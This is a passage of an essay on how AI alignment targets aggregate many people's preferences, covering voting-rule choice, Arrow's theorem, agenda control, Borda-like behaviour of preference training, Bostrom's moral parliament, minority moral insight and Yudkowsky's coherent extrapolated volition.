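Deciding who is counted before anyone sees the results helps only if the results are hard to guess. An early decision constrains a designer who plans to use extrapolated volition, because nobody knows what farmers or fishermen would want after long reflection. But a designer who plans to survey present opinion already knows roughly how much water each group wants, and can choose whom to count with that in mind.

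## Which aggregation rule is used, and who chooses it

After deciding whom to count and with what weight, a designer must still choose a rule for combining their answers. Suppose 100 people rank three policies for the river. Policy A lets farms take 80% of the summer flow, B 50% and C 20%.

| Number of people | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | A | B | C |
| 35 | C | B | A |
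| 25 | B | C | A |

Four common rules produce three different winners.

| Rule | Result | Winner |
|---|---|---|
| Plurality: the most first choices wins | A 40, C 35, B 25 | A |
| Runoff: the top two under plurality face each other | C beats A by 60 to 40 | C |
| Pairwise majority: the option that beats each of the others wins | B beats A by 60 to 40 and C by 65 to 35 | B |
| Borda count: two points for a first choice, one for a second | B 125, C 95, A 80 | B |

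Someone who knows these opinions and chooses the rule therefore chooses the winner, even if he has no vote. The farming company that found it too expensive to bribe 1,000 people would only need to bribe him. He may only have to change one number in the rule. Suppose a first choice is worth one point, a second choice s points, and a third choice nothing. A then scores 40, B scores 25 + 75s, and C scores 35 + 25s. All three tie when s is 0.2. A wins below that and B wins above it, so changing s from 0.15 to 0.25 moves the policy by 30 percentage points.

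### Arrow's theorem

If one rule were clearly the fairest, the designer would have no choice to abuse. In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no rule has all of a short list of attractive properties. His theorem covers rules that turn people's rankings of at least three options into one consistent group ranking, whatever the individual rankings are. No such rule meets all of these conditions:

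1. Unanimity: if everyone ranks X above Y, the group ranking does too.
2. Independence: the group's ranking of X and Y depends only on how people rank those two, and not on their opinion of Z.
3. No dictator: there is nobody whose preferences always become the group's.

Plurality violates independence. It puts A ahead of B by 40 to 25, but if C drops out, the 35 people who preferred C switch to B, and B wins by 60 to 40. Anyone who can add or remove C can therefore decide whether A or B wins.

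The theorem shows that a designer has to give up at least one of the conditions, so he can't defend his rule as the only one that meets them all. If he gives up independence, which most voting rules violate, whoever draws up the list of options may also gain power. The theorem doesn't show that every rule has a hidden dictator, or that a designer can get any result he likes.

Like the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, Arrow's theorem doesn't apply when preferences are single-peaked, as they are in the river example. Pairwise majority voting then meets all of Arrow's conditions, provided the number of people is odd so that there are no ties. Majorities in the example rank B above C and C above A, so a designer who chose plurality to get A could not use Arrow's theorem to justify that choice.

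The theorem also doesn't apply to rules that use the strength of people's preferences. A commenter in *A Difficulty in the Concept of CEV* (2013), an online discussion of extrapolated volition, thought a 1955 theorem by John Harsanyi was more relevant. Harsanyi assumed that individuals and the group all make consistent choices under risk, and that the group is indifferent between two options whenever everyone in it is. The group's preferences must then be a weighted sum of the individuals' preferences. The designer still has to choose the weights.

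### Controlling the order of votes

The political scientist Richard McKelvey found a different source of power in 1976. He studied majority votes on policies that vary along two or more dimensions, where each voter prefers policies closer to their own ideal. Usually, every policy loses to some other policy. McKelvey proved that in such cases a series of majority votes can lead from any policy to any other.

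Suppose equal numbers of teachers, lawyers and nurses are choosing how candid and how warm an AI system should be, each on a scale from 0 to 100. Teachers want 40 for candour and 30 for warmth, lawyers want 70 and 30, and nurses want 55 and 60. They start from a compromise of 55 and 40, then choose between each new proposal and the previous winner.

| Candour, warmth | Distance from teachers' ideal | From lawyers' | From nurses' | Who prefers it to the row above |
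|---|---|---|---|---|
| 55, 40 | 18.0 | 18.0 | 20.0 | |
| 55, 21 | 17.5 | 17.5 | 39.0 | Teachers and lawyers |
| 25, 36 | 16.2 | 45.4 | 38.4 | Teachers and nurses |
| 90, 70 | 64.0 | 44.7 | 36.4 | Lawyers and nurses |

After three majority votes, the group adopted a policy that everyone likes less than the one they started with. Whoever chose the proposals and decided when to stop voting got the outcome they wanted without casting a vote.

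The person setting the agenda can steer majority voting to an absurd result only if they know what people want and the voters judge each proposal without looking ahead. In this example, a last vote between the final policy and the original compromise would also restore the compromise, by three groups to none.

The danger could arise without anyone plotting if a developer replaced its AI model whenever most users preferred the new version. Every update might win its comparison while users ended up with a model they liked less than the one from a year earlier. The developer could check for this by comparing each new version with much older ones as well as with the current one.

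### The rule inside preference training

Developers who use preference training are also choosing an aggregation rule. An and Du point out that the formula a developer uses to measure a model's errors during training acts as one, though often no one examines it that way.

Ranking outputs by how often people prefer them to a random alternative, as preference training does under ideal conditions, is the Borda count. Anand Siththaranjan, Cassidy Laidlaw and Dylan Hadfield-Menell drew attention to this in 2023, although the underlying mathematics goes back to Ernst Zermelo's work on tournaments in 1929. When the reward model fits the data as well as possible, it satisfies

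average of σ(r(y) − r(z)) = share of comparisons that y wins

where the average is over the rival outputs z. The left side rises with r(y), so both sides put the outputs in the same order. In the river example, people prefer B to a randomly chosen rival 62.5% of the time, C 47.5% and A 40%, which is the same order as under the Borda count.

The Borda count can disagree with the majority. Suppose 60 evaluators rank three replies in the order X, Y, Z, and 40 rank them Y, Z, X. X beats each of the others by 60 to 40, but Y wins the Borda count by 140 points to 120 because nobody ranks it last. Halpern and colleagues describe the Borda count as favouring broad acceptability and report the criticism that this rewards bland answers.

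Which rule protects better against corrupted values depends on who has been corrupted. The Borda count lets the 40 evaluators overrule an honest majority if corruption turned them against X, but it protects them as an honest minority if corruption made the other 60 put X first. A designer who doesn't know which group was corrupted can't tell which rule to use.

Small technical decisions can also change the winner. Halpern and colleagues note that many developers replace evaluators' divided votes on each pair with the majority's verdict before training. This turns the Borda count into the Copeland rule, which ranks options by how many pairwise contests they win, and X then wins. The winner can also depend on which replies evaluators see, even without near-copies. With self-comparisons again counted as ties, Y leads only when Z makes up more than a fifth of the replies sampled. An engineer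 who filters out poor replies like Z to save evaluators' time might therefore change which good reply wins.

Luise Ge and colleagues proved in 2024 that real reward models can violate even unanimity. *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (Hollender and Kraiczy, 2026) gives an example with a single evaluator, who cares a lot about warmth and a little about candour. Reply a is much more candid than b, while c is slightly warmer than b and slightly less candid, so she prefers both a and c to b. The reward model can place only a limited total weight on the two qualities. Training reduces its error most by putting almost all of that weight on candour, so that a scores far above the other replies. The model then scores b above c, although the only evaluator it learned from prefers c.

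When several evaluators disagree, their disagreement can limit the weights in a similar way, and the model can then misrank two replies even when all the evaluators agree on which is better. Hollender and Kraiczy showed that the problem can persist with more flexible reward models, including small neural networks. They also treat written principles as voters, so a reply that is less helpful and more toxic than another could still score higher. For simple reward models, they showed that unanimous rankings are preserved if the comparisons cover every direction of difference evenly. These results don't establish how often the problem occurs in large models.

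Paul Gölz, Nika Haghtalab and Kunhe Yang (2025) studied distortion, the loss that comes from ignoring how strongly people feel. It is the average benefit of the best possible policy divided by the average benefit of the policy the method chooses, in the worst case that fits the comparisons. They measured benefits on a scale from 0 to 1 and used η to represent how strongly an evaluator's choices respond to differences in benefit. If η is 20, an evaluator has about an 88% chance of picking a reply that is 0.1 better for her than the alternative.

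According to Halpern and colleagues, if nothing limits how far training moves the model, the worst-case distortion of preference training when η is large is at least about η and at most roughly proportional to η². Nash learning from human feedback reduces the worst case to about η/2, and no method that uses one comparison per evaluator can do better. Nash learning looks for a model whose replies do as well as possible against those of any rival model. If majorities prefer X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X, the model gives each reply some of the time instead of one chosen arbitrarily. But when one reply beats all the others, as X does in the earlier example, the model always gives that reply, so the 40 evaluators who put X last never get a reply they prefer.

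Another fix is to ask each person for more comparisons. If each person compares only one pair of replies, a population with no preference between them looks the same as one split evenly between people with strong opposing views. Halpern and colleagues report that two comparisons per person can be enough to tell these populations apart under certain conditions. Wojtowicz and colleagues instead derive methods that maximise the total benefit while limiting how much any person or group may lose, though the designer has to choose that limit.

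### Bargaining with people who want to hurt others

The philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed that delegates for each person's extrapolated volition negotiate in an imagined parliament instead of voting. If they can't agree, a randomly chosen person decides everything. In *A problem with the most recently published version of CEV*, Thomas Cederborg argues that this rule gives extra power to people who want to hurt others, even though everyone has the same chance of being chosen.

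Suppose 99% of people want roughly the same good future, worth 1 to each of them, and an empty future is worth 0. The other 1% sincerely want everyone else to suffer, in a future worth −100 to the victims. If negotiations fail, an ordinary person can expect

0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × (−100) = −0.01

Because this is worse than an empty future, ordinary people's delegates would let the 1% use all the world's resources as they liked, in return for a promise not to hurt anyone. Yudkowsky accepted the objection in a note on Arbital's page about the proposal, writing that such people "can steal the entire future".

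More generally, if a share p of people want to inflict a harm h times as large as the value of a good future, ordinary people would give up p(1 + h) of that value to avoid the random choice. The power of the 1% therefore grows with their cruelty, whereas a simple vote would give them 1% of the weight however cruel they were. They would also carry out the harm if chosen, so treating it as a bluff would not help.

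One critic replied that real fanatics are rare, and that probably nobody would still want eternal torture after reflection. If one person in a million did, and h were 100, the others would give up only about 0.01% of the value. But if the worst suffering were a million times as bad as a good future is good, the same fraction could take everything. The critic also suggested that minds designed for happiness might be capable of about as much joy as suffering. That would reduce h to about 1, and the original 1% could take only 2%.

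The critic would also exclude fanatics. Cederborg answers that the rule would still favour whichever remaining people were most determined to hurt others. He thinks the deeper fault is that an AI system could adopt other people's preferences about a person without giving that person meaningful influence over which ones it adopts. He proposes giving everyone that influence, which he considers necessary but not sufficient.

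The remedy would make it harder to turn the system against Steve, but it needs a way to decide which preferences are about him. If Steve pollutes a shared well, his neighbours' wish to stop him is also about him, but he should not have much power to block it. Giving everyone a veto over any change that makes their situation worse by their own standards would be no better. Two people from rival groups, each wanting nobody outside their own group to prosper, could together block any improvement to anyone's life.

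A simpler repair is to make the result of failed negotiations an empty future instead of a random person's choice. The 1% could then no longer threaten anybody with torture, though they could still refuse to agree. The fallback therefore matters as much as the rules of negotiation. Cederborg points out that the flaw went unnoticed for many years, so a well-meaning designer could easily have given power to cruel people by mistake.

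### Choosing a rule for choosing rules

A designer who doesn't want this responsibility could let people vote on the rule. Suppose the 100 people in the river example choose between plurality, the runoff and the Borda count. They know which policy each rule would produce and care only about that. The 40 who want A then rank plurality first, the Borda count second and the runoff third, and everyone else also ranks the rules by their policies. Whichever of the three rules they use for this vote wins it, and adding earlier votes to choose the voting rule wouldn't change that.

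In *Choosing How to Choose* (2004), the economists Salvador Barberà and Matthew Jackson call a voting rule self-stable if a vote held under that rule would not replace it. In their model, each rule sets how many votes it takes to change the status quo, and people prefer rules that suit how often they expect to want change. Suppose 60 of 100 people are cautious and want a two-thirds requirement, while 40 want a simple majority. Under majority rule, the 60 can vote in the two-thirds requirement, so majority rule is not self-stable. The two-thirds rule is self-stable because the 40 don't have enough votes to change it back. Some populations have no self-stable rule, which may be one reason constitutions often make it harder to amend their rules than to pass ordinary laws.

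Self-stability keeps a rule in place, but it doesn't make the rule fair. Dictatorship is self-stable too, as long as the dictator likes it.

People also care about how a group makes decisions, not just the results, so they might agree on principles for a rule even when they disagree about the river. In 2023, Marie Schmidtlein and Ulle Endriss proposed a procedure called Voting by Axioms. People put principles in order, and the first principle that leaves only one possible outcome decides the question. In the river example, "an option that beats every other in a majority vote must win" leads to B, while "the option with the most first choices must win" leads to A. The outcome therefore depends on the order of the principles, and somebody has to choose that order or choose a rule for choosing it.

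Abramowitz and Mattei (2025) found in *Axiomatic Choice* that a group can break its own principles by applying them one case at a time. The group's decisions across all possible cases amount to a new rule, which may violate principles about the rule as a whole, such as that nobody should ever gain by lying. This can't happen if every principle concerns only which outcomes are acceptable for given opinions. People can also tailor principles to suit themselves. Abramowitz and Mattei imagine a researcher who wants a plurality vote on a conference's best paper unless his own paper wins, in which case he would accept any rule.

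In *A problem shared by many different alignment targets*, Cederborg argues that leaving the choice of rule to an AI system can't work, because people who disagree about how to settle disagreements will also disagree about which answer is correct. A system that can name the best rule must already contain a standard for judging rules, chosen by whoever built it. A critic expected the first powerful systems to follow instructions, and saw them as a step towards a system that serves everyone. Cederborg allows that an instruction-following system might be useful as an assistant. For example, it could work out what each rule would do in thousands of cases and might have revealed the flaw in the parliament, but people would still have to recognise the result as bad.

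Yudkowsky was describing this regress when he said that handing decisions to humanity is itself a decision. He wanted humanity to be able to rewrite its starting rule, so he had doubts about requiring compromise from the beginning. People would then have to compromise even on whether to stop compromising. But he accepted that different starting rules might lead to different final ones, each the best by its own standard. He didn't mind which one humanity reached as long as the outcome was a good place to live. That is reasonable if all the likely outcomes are good, but the programmers would still have influenced which one people got.

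### Limiting the designer's choice

If someone has to choose the rule, other people can at least make the choice harder to abuse by requiring the designer to commit to a rule before anyone answers. He then can't calculate the winner under every rule and pick the one that gives the result he wants. As with the choice of whom to count, this works less well if he can guess what people will say. The commitment also has to cover the list of options, how comparisons are sampled, how much a second choice counts and what happens if negotiations fail, because he could otherwise use any of these to change the result.

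An early commitment can also preserve mistakes. A project bound to Bostrom's fallback would have had to keep it even after Cederborg explained the problem. It would be safer to allow corrections but apply them only to questions people have not yet answered.

Publishing the rule lets others object to it, but they also need the anonymized answers to check its effect. In the river example, they would see that 60 of the 100 people rank plurality's winner last. A trained model is harder to check because its rule depends on the sampling, the labels and the form of the reward model. An and Du suggest using principles such as unanimity to audit trained systems. An auditor could look for pairs of replies where all the evaluators prefer one reply but the model scores the other higher. But publication also helps people work out which lies would benefit them.

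Outside reviewers can find flaws that the designers missed, as Cederborg did. As with reviews of an AI system's plans, letting them only reject a rule, with published reasons, is safer than letting them rewrite it. Arrow's theorem rules out a perfect rule, so reviewers can't certify one, but they can reject a rule that lets a cruel 1% of people take everything.

A designer could also act only when several rules pick the same option. This would prevent him from getting A just by choosing plurality, although he might still try to fill the list with rules that favor A. Requiring agreement would also leave many questions undecided. No policy in the river example wins under all four rules, and even 60% of first choices was not enough for X to win the Borda count. With three options, an option is certain to win under all four rules only if more than two-thirds of people rank it first, and with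 ten options it takes more than 90%. When no option wins under every rule, the existing policy would probably stay in force, which would suit the farmers if they already had 80% of the water.

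## What happens to minority moral insight

Medians, caps and majority votes protect an AI system's target by limiting the effect of unusual answers. But the first people to recognise a wrong also give unusual answers, so these rules limit their influence too.

### Twenty corrupted people and twenty who see further

Suppose 960 of the 1,000 people in the river survey give answers centred on 50. Another 20 answer 100, because the farming company has flattered them for years. The last 20 answer 0, because they have watched fish die slowly in shallow water every August and have concluded that fish suffer and that this matters. Assume these 20 are right, and that the others would agree if they thought about it as carefully.

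The mean is 50. The 20 people who care about the fish together lower it by one point, and the company's friends raise it by one point. A trimmed mean that drops the lowest 2% and highest 2% of answers discards the answers of both groups.

The same 1,000 people could give the same answers for different reasons. Suppose the people at 100 have learned that the valley's grain is keeping strangers alive in a famine abroad, and the people at 0 are friends of a hotel owner who wants a pretty view. The insight is now at the other end of the scale. Any rule that uses only the numbers must give the same result in both cases, so it can't favour insight in one without favouring corruption in the other.

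The same is true in the error model, where averaging treats someone's escape from a shared push as one more individual error to cancel.

The minority may also shrink once people start using the system. In the drift model, everyone's views move closer to the average, including those of the 20 people who care about the fish, so each new survey would record less dissent.

### When most people are wrong

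Condorcet's theorem also works in reverse. If each voter is right with probability 0.4, a majority of three is right about 35% of the time and a majority of 101 about 2% of the time. With 1,001 voters, the chance is less than one in a billion. A single person chosen at random would be right 40% of the time, so on such questions a single controller is much more likely to be right than a crowd.

In *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*, Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017) asked art professionals to estimate the prices of twentieth-century works. For a work worth $100,000, the average professional had a 30% chance of correctly placing it above $30,000, but the majority did so only 10% of the time. Each professional knew that expensive works are rare and so leaned towards a low price. That is sensible for one person, but a vote counts the same knowledge again for every voter. Moral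 questions may have a similar problem. If each person reasons that a custom almost everyone accepts is probably fine, a vote counts that one weak argument once for every voter.

An AI developer would face a mixture of questions. Suppose each person has a 60% chance of being right on nine-tenths of them and a 40% chance on the rest, which are harder. A majority vote of 101 people would then get about 88% of all the questions right, compared with 58% for a random individual, and would stay ahead as long as fewer than half the questions were the harder ones. However, the majority would get nearly all the harder questions wrong, and these may include the most serious ones.

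### Slavery and the wrongs nobody has noticed

In 1688 four settlers in Germantown, Pennsylvania, signed a protest against slavery and took it to their local Quaker meeting. The meeting passed it to a higher one, which passed it on again, and nobody acted on it. Quakers in the region didn't forbid members to own slaves until 1776. If someone had averaged the views of free colonists in 1688, the four men's views would have made almost no difference to the result.

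Including enslaved people's values would have helped more than looking for free people with unusual moral insight. In Jamaica a century later, enslaved people made up about nine-tenths of the population, and they already knew that slavery was wrong. Some apparent failures of moral insight therefore result from excluding the people affected. But including victims works only when they can speak for themselves. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay by Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill, points out that much past progress came from groups who campaigned for themselves, and that chickens can't do this. Developers might also design digital minds that never complain.

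A majority is most likely to be wrong when most voters gain from a practice, have heard the same defence of it, and never hear from its victims. Williams (2015) argues in *The Possibility of an Ongoing Moral Catastrophe* that we are probably committing a moral catastrophe now without knowing it. By this he means serious, large-scale wrongdoing for which many members of a society share responsibility.

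Williams's first argument is inductive. Almost every past society did terrible things that many of its members sincerely thought right. The Romans prided themselves on having abolished human sacrifice while they kept slaves and crucified people. He doubts that ours is the first generation to get everything right, especially since his own parents grew up when people took racial segregation for granted.

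His second argument is that there are many ways to go wrong. We might be mistaken about animals, abortion, prisons, foreign poverty or our duties to future people. If someone is 95% confident about each of 15 independent issues, their confidence that they are right about all of them should be

0.95¹⁵ ≈ 0.46

so they should think it more likely than not that at least one is a catastrophe. The result depends heavily on independence. If the 15 mistakes always occurred together, the risk would be only 5%, and if no two could occur together it would be 75%. Williams thinks his figure is conservative, because the true list is longer and some of the mistakes exclude each other. For example, we can't be punishing the same criminals both too harshly and too leniently.

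That example also limits how far the argument supports dissenters. The argument gives us reason to think that some minority is right, but not to believe any particular minority, and many minority views contradict each other. The majority could also still be right about most things.

Williams assumes that objective moral truths exist, but the argument also works if the standard is what people would think on informed reflection. His remedy is to speed up intellectual progress and keep institutions easy to change. He cites the Corwin Amendment as a warning. The US Congress passed it in 1861, and if the states had ratified it, it would have permanently denied the federal government the power to abolish slavery. An AI system that locked in today's average values would risk entrenching moral errors in the same way.

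### Giving more votes to better judges

If some people judge better than others, the obvious remedy is to give them more votes. For independent voters on a yes-or-no question, the best weight for someone who is right with probability p is proportional to

ln(p / (1 − p))

A person who is right 90% of the time should have about 5.4 times the weight of someone who is right 60% of the time. She could then overrule two such people, who would outvote her if votes were equal. Someone who is right only 40% of the time has a negative weight, so the system should count their vote as a vote for the opposite answer.

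A developer has to know p to use this formula, and measuring p requires questions with known answers. John Stuart Mill relied on education and occupation instead. In *Thoughts on Parliamentary Reform* (1859), he suggested that if an unskilled labourer had one vote, a skilled labourer should have two, and a lawyer, doctor or clergyman five or six. He later added that the educated should never have enough extra votes to outweigh everybody else.

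David Estlund accepts that education may improve judgment. But in *Democratic Authority* (2008), he objects to Mill's plan to give educated people more votes because they may also share biases, perhaps ones nobody has identified, that do more harm than their education does good. People with fewer votes could reasonably reject the plan for that reason. Many defenders of slavery were lawyers and clergymen, which supports his objection. Whoever sets the test of competence can also abuse it, as officials in the American South did when they used literacy tests to keep Black citizens from voting.

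### Answers that are more popular than people expect

Prelec and his colleagues devised a way to find knowledgeable people without deciding in advance who they are. They ask each person for an answer and a prediction of how others will answer. They then choose the answer that is more popular than people predicted, which they call the surprisingly popular answer.

For example, when asked whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania, most people wrongly answer "yes" and expect nearly everyone to agree. Those who know that the capital is Harrisburg expect to be in the minority. The average predicted vote for "yes" is therefore higher than the actual vote, so the method selects "no".

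Weighting votes by confidence can't reliably identify a correct minority answer. Prelec and colleagues prove this with two imaginary questions that have different correct answers, but on which ideal reasoners vote in the same proportions and with the same confidence. Only the reasoners' predictions of how others will vote distinguish the two questions.

| | First question | Second question |
|---|---|---|
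| Share voting yes | 67% | 67% |
| Confidence of those voting yes | 67% | 67% |
| Confidence of those voting no | 83% | 83% |
| Average prediction of the share voting yes | 81% | 42% |
| Correct answer | No | Yes |

Across 490 questions about state capitals, general knowledge, skin lesions and art prices, the method made 21.3% fewer errors than majority voting. The reduction was 48% for the capitals but only 14% for general knowledge. In the art study, the method in effect classed a work as expensive when about a quarter of voters judged it to be, instead of half.

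The method avoids Estlund's objection because it doesn't use anyone's credentials. As Seung told Princeton Engineering, "potentially anyone could be identified as an expert."

Prelec and colleagues say that the method also suits questions whose answers nobody can check, such as legal disputes or artistic merit. But they tested it only on four kinds of question with checkable answers, and values may not meet the conditions that make the method work. Suppose 980 of 1,000 people accept a custom and 20 think it a terrible wrong. If the 980 expect 0.5% of people to object and the 20 expect 1%, the average prediction is about 0.5%. The true share is 2%, higher than predicted, so the method selects the objectors' view. It would do the same if the 20 belonged to a new cult that wanted to bring back human sacrifice, because nobody would have expected that view either.

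The method works for capitals because more people say "no" if Philadelphia isn't the capital than would if it were, and people have a rough idea of both figures. For a moral question, they would need to know how many people would object to the custom if it were wrong and how many would object if it were harmless. Without that knowledge, an answer may be surprisingly popular only because it is new. Prelec told Scientific American, in *Hive Mind*, that minorities can be badly wrong, but that people with more knowledge often know that others don't share it.

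People could also manipulate the result by predicting low support for the answer they favour. Prelec and colleagues suggest discouraging this with payments based on the Bayesian truth serum, but these are a weak deterrent when the stakes are high.

### Asking which value is wiser

In *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (2024), Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman also reject averaging, which they say selects "the fat middle of wisdom". They propose collecting judgments about how values relate to one another.

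1. A chatbot asks each participant how an AI system should respond in a difficult situation, such as a Christian girl asking for advice about abortion. If someone offers a slogan, the chatbot asks what they pay attention to when they make choices of that kind. It summarises the answer on a values card, which they can correct.
2. A language model writes short stories about people who move from one participant's value to another's. Other participants say whether the person in the story became wiser.
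3. If a majority says yes, the researchers draw an arrow from the first value to the second. The values and arrows together form a moral graph.
4. The researchers rank the values with PageRank, the method Google first used to rank web pages. A value does well if people judge it wiser than other values that themselves do well.

In a trial, 500 Americans, representative of the country by age, sex and politics, produced a graph of 85 values and 100 arrows. The process took about 15 minutes per person. Of the participants, 89.1% felt that it had represented them well, and 89% thought their value had ended up in a fair place in the graph.

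The trial also hinted that the method can raise the ranking of views held by people with relevant experience. In 60 conversations, a participant said she had had or considered an abortion, and these women most often expressed the value "Informed Autonomy". As the researchers added more participants' judgments, this value rose in the PageRank order but slipped slightly in a simple count of votes. This evidence covers only one value on one question, and personal experience is only a rough sign of insight.

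The method uses more than people's positions, so the impossibility in the river example doesn't apply. The company's friends would have to convince other people that someone who came to share their view had grown wiser. The ranking also lets a value rise by small steps. Few colonists in 1688 would have accepted the whole case against slavery at once. But a majority might have agreed that it is wiser to keep families together than merely to obey the law, and might later have agreed to a further step.

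But each step still needs a majority, and a series of majority-approved steps can end badly, as it did when the teachers, lawyers and nurses ended up with a policy they all disliked. Klingefjord and colleagues found only one small cycle in their graph, which is reassuring, but the graph covers just three situations. The stories are a bigger weakness, because GPT-4 wrote them to make each change look like a plausible gain in wisdom, and the researchers acknowledge that a convincing story might sway people. They could test this by writing an equally good story about the opposite change and checking whether people approve of that too.

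### Seats in a moral parliament

A moral parliament gives a minority influence without anyone first deciding whether the minority is right. Bostrom originally suggested it for a single person who is unsure which moral theory is true. Each theory gets delegates in proportion to how likely the person thinks it is, and the delegates bargain over what to do. If the delegates represent people instead, 20 people out of 1,000 get 2% of the seats.

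Bargaining can give those seats more than 2% of the influence over the result. Suppose two parties with 480 seats each disagree about nine issues but don't care much about the river. The 20 delegates who want to save the fish can offer one party their votes on all nine issues in return for its votes to leave more water in the river. But the farming company's 20 friends can make the same kind of offer. The group that negotiates better wins, and if both negotiate equally well, they may cancel out as they did in the average.

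Without such deals, a proportional share may be too little. If 2% of a slave society opposed slavery and got 2% of what they wanted, 98% of enslaved people would remain enslaved. Proportional influence works better where people can divide the thing in dispute, or where one group cares about it much more than the other.

Klingefjord and colleagues add that bargaining is hard to organise on a large scale, because everyone has to say which trade-offs they would accept.

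### Whether reflection or trade would help

These devices would matter little if everyone came to hold the best moral views after enough reflection, but Forethought doubts that they would. People now agree on the value of health and wealth partly because these are useful for almost any purpose. Once technology has supplied enough of them, people will have to decide what they want for its own sake, and may disagree far more. The essay compares reflection to walking. Two people who start together will still be close after ten metres, but they may be far apart after a hundred miles.

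Moorhouse and MacAskill reach this conclusion whether or not there are objective moral truths. If there are, the truth may seem so alien that people avoid learning it, or learn it and don't want to act on it. If there aren't, people who start with different intuitions and reflect in different ways have little reason to agree in detail. Even two people who both want as much happiness as possible might disagree about which experiences are best. Moorhouse and MacAskill also expect many people to ignore their own idealised conclusions, or to choose advisers who never question their basic beliefs, as politicians do.

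This is a strong argument against expecting full agreement about the best possible future, but a weaker one against expecting agreement that a particular practice is wrong, since people can reject slavery for very different reasons.

Forethought places more hope in trade. Most people might care little about the welfare of digital minds, for example, so a minority who care a lot could pay for better treatment. Forethought considers this possible even if as few as one person in a million has the right values and wants to act on them. A larger group is also more likely to include people with rare moral insight, which is a reason to include many people that doesn't depend on averaging. If one person in 1,000 has a crucial insight, a random group of 10 has about a 1% chance of including such a person, and a group of 10,000 is almost certain to. Averaging everyone's values would lose most of the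 benefit of including them, but trade might preserve it.

Trade is less promising where the majority profits from the wrong. In 1833, Britain in effect bought out its slave owners for £20 million, about 40% of a year's government spending. A small minority could never have afforded that price, and Britain gave nothing to the people who had been enslaved. Forethought adds that a majority could simply ban what a minority values. Someone could also threaten to mistreat animals to extract resources from people who care about them, as the cruel 1% could do in Bostrom's parliament.

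### Leaders who claim to see further

The case for protecting moral insight is easy to abuse. A single controller who wants 90 can say that the other 999 people are like the Quakers' neighbours and will one day thank her. She may believe it, as Williams thinks many crusaders, inquisitors and conquistadors believed they were doing good.

Suppose a group includes 20 corrupted people and 20 with unusual moral insight. Half of the corrupted people ask for control of the AI system, claiming better moral insight than others, but only two of the insightful people do, because the rest would rather persuade people. Then 10 of the 12 who ask are corrupted. These figures are invented, but asking for control on the grounds of moral insight is a bad sign wherever corruption makes people more eager for power than insight does.

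Forethought argues that an ordinary person who expects little moral agreement shouldn't respond by seeking power. In its example, someone who has a billionth of the world's power and multiplies it a hundredfold adds only about a millionth of the value they would get from controlling everything. They could probably do more good by assuming that people can come to agree, and working to make the future safer and better for everyone. But Forethought makes an exception for anyone who could multiply their power enormously, which might include the head of a leading AI company.

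Yudkowsky draws a stricter line for human beings. He thinks nobody should believe a politician who claims to be following the deeper wishes of someone who has heard the argument and still disagrees. On this view, people who see a wrong first have a right to argue and organise, but not to rule. British abolitionists argued and organised with some success. In 1792, about 390,000 people signed petitions to Parliament against the slave trade, roughly a century after four men had signed the protest in Germantown. Persuasion was slow, though, and Parliament didn't ban the trade until 1807. Persuasion is also a less reliable test of insight if AI systems can make true and false claims equally convincing.

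One compromise would give small groups more power to stop an action than to start one, as Yudkowsky's proposal does for people's extrapolated volitions. Twenty people who care about the fish in a river could then block a new dam, but friends of the company that wants the dam could not force anyone to build it. However, a power to block change protects whatever is already happening, and American slave owners used theirs to delay abolition for decades.

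## The coherence requirement in extrapolated volition

Yudkowsky's higher bar for starting an action than for stopping one is part of a more general test, the coherence requirement, under which an AI system acts only where many people's extrapolated volitions agree strongly and clearly. The test could remove corruption in two ways. Working out what people would want under better conditions should correct some of it within each person, and ignoring whatever they still disagree about should remove much of the rest. Unlike averaging, this procedure may not produce an answer.

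### Four changes to each person

In Yudkowsky's example, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A because he thinks the diamond is there, but it is in box B. Fred decides to take box A, but his volition is to have box B. To find people's volitions on harder questions, the system would model those people with four changes.

1. They know more. Fred would then ask for box B.
2. They think faster, which includes thinking better. Someone who plans to reach a banana with an elaborate system of ropes and sticks might find a much simpler way after another week's thought.
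3. They are more the people they wish they were. Suppose Fred decides to kill Steve and says it is to protect others, when really he hates him. Fred also believes that hatred never justifies killing, and hopes to outgrow it. Without the hatred he would be horrified by his plan, so killing Steve is not part of his volition.
4. They have grown up farther together. People form their values in company, so the system would model them influencing one another instead of thinking alone in a padded cell.

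The third change is the most direct remedy for corruption, but it works only if people's ideals are intact. The flattered manager may still admire people who share credit. But if flattery has also taught him to admire people who take whatever they can get, he would become worse by becoming more like the person he wishes to be. Yudkowsky accepts that extrapolation has to start "from the foothills of your current self". More knowledge might still correct the manager's ideals, so, as in the dispute over dictators, the outcome depends heavily on whether he learns before he changes himself.

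### Spread, muddle and distance

The system also has to judge how far to trust its predictions. Yudkowsky proposed three rough measures, which he expected to replace with something better.

Spread is uncertainty about what the extrapolated person would want. There is spread if someone has a 30% chance of wanting a banana tomorrow, depending on events nobody can foresee, but none if they will predictably want one.

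Muddle is self-contradiction, as when someone would not want a banana if they got one but would complain if they didn't. Arbital describes a person who prefers onions to pineapple on pizza, pineapple to mushrooms, and mushrooms to onions. This person still clearly prefers pizza that isn't poisoned, so muddle about one question doesn't have to affect other questions.

Distance is how hard it would be to explain the result to the person as they are now. At a short distance, they would readily agree with it. At a medium distance, it would seem obvious to them only after a long education. At a long distance, they would find it incomprehensible.

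Being more the person one wishes to be can increase or decrease the spread. Someone who can't decide what kind of person to become is unpredictable on thousands of other questions. But someone torn between living in Detroit and Salt Lake City might predictably move to Australia if they were nicer. When spread and muddle are too great, Yudkowsky wants the system never to guess, but to leave the question open, call a programmer or shut down safely.

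### Scoring agreement

Coherence increases as more people actively agree, and as they hold the wish more strongly or on the basis of a more settled philosophy. It falls as more people disagree, though muddled opposition counts for less. Yudkowsky gave no formula for cases like his strong, clear 10% against a weak, muddled 60%. One could illustrate the idea, though this is not his method, by multiplying each group's share of the population by the strength and clarity of its wish, both on a scale from 0 to 1:

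0.6 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.06

0.1 × 0.9 × 1 = 0.09

The 10% win. If the 60% felt twice as strongly, they would score 0.12 and win instead, so whoever decides how to measure strength and clarity has a lot of power.

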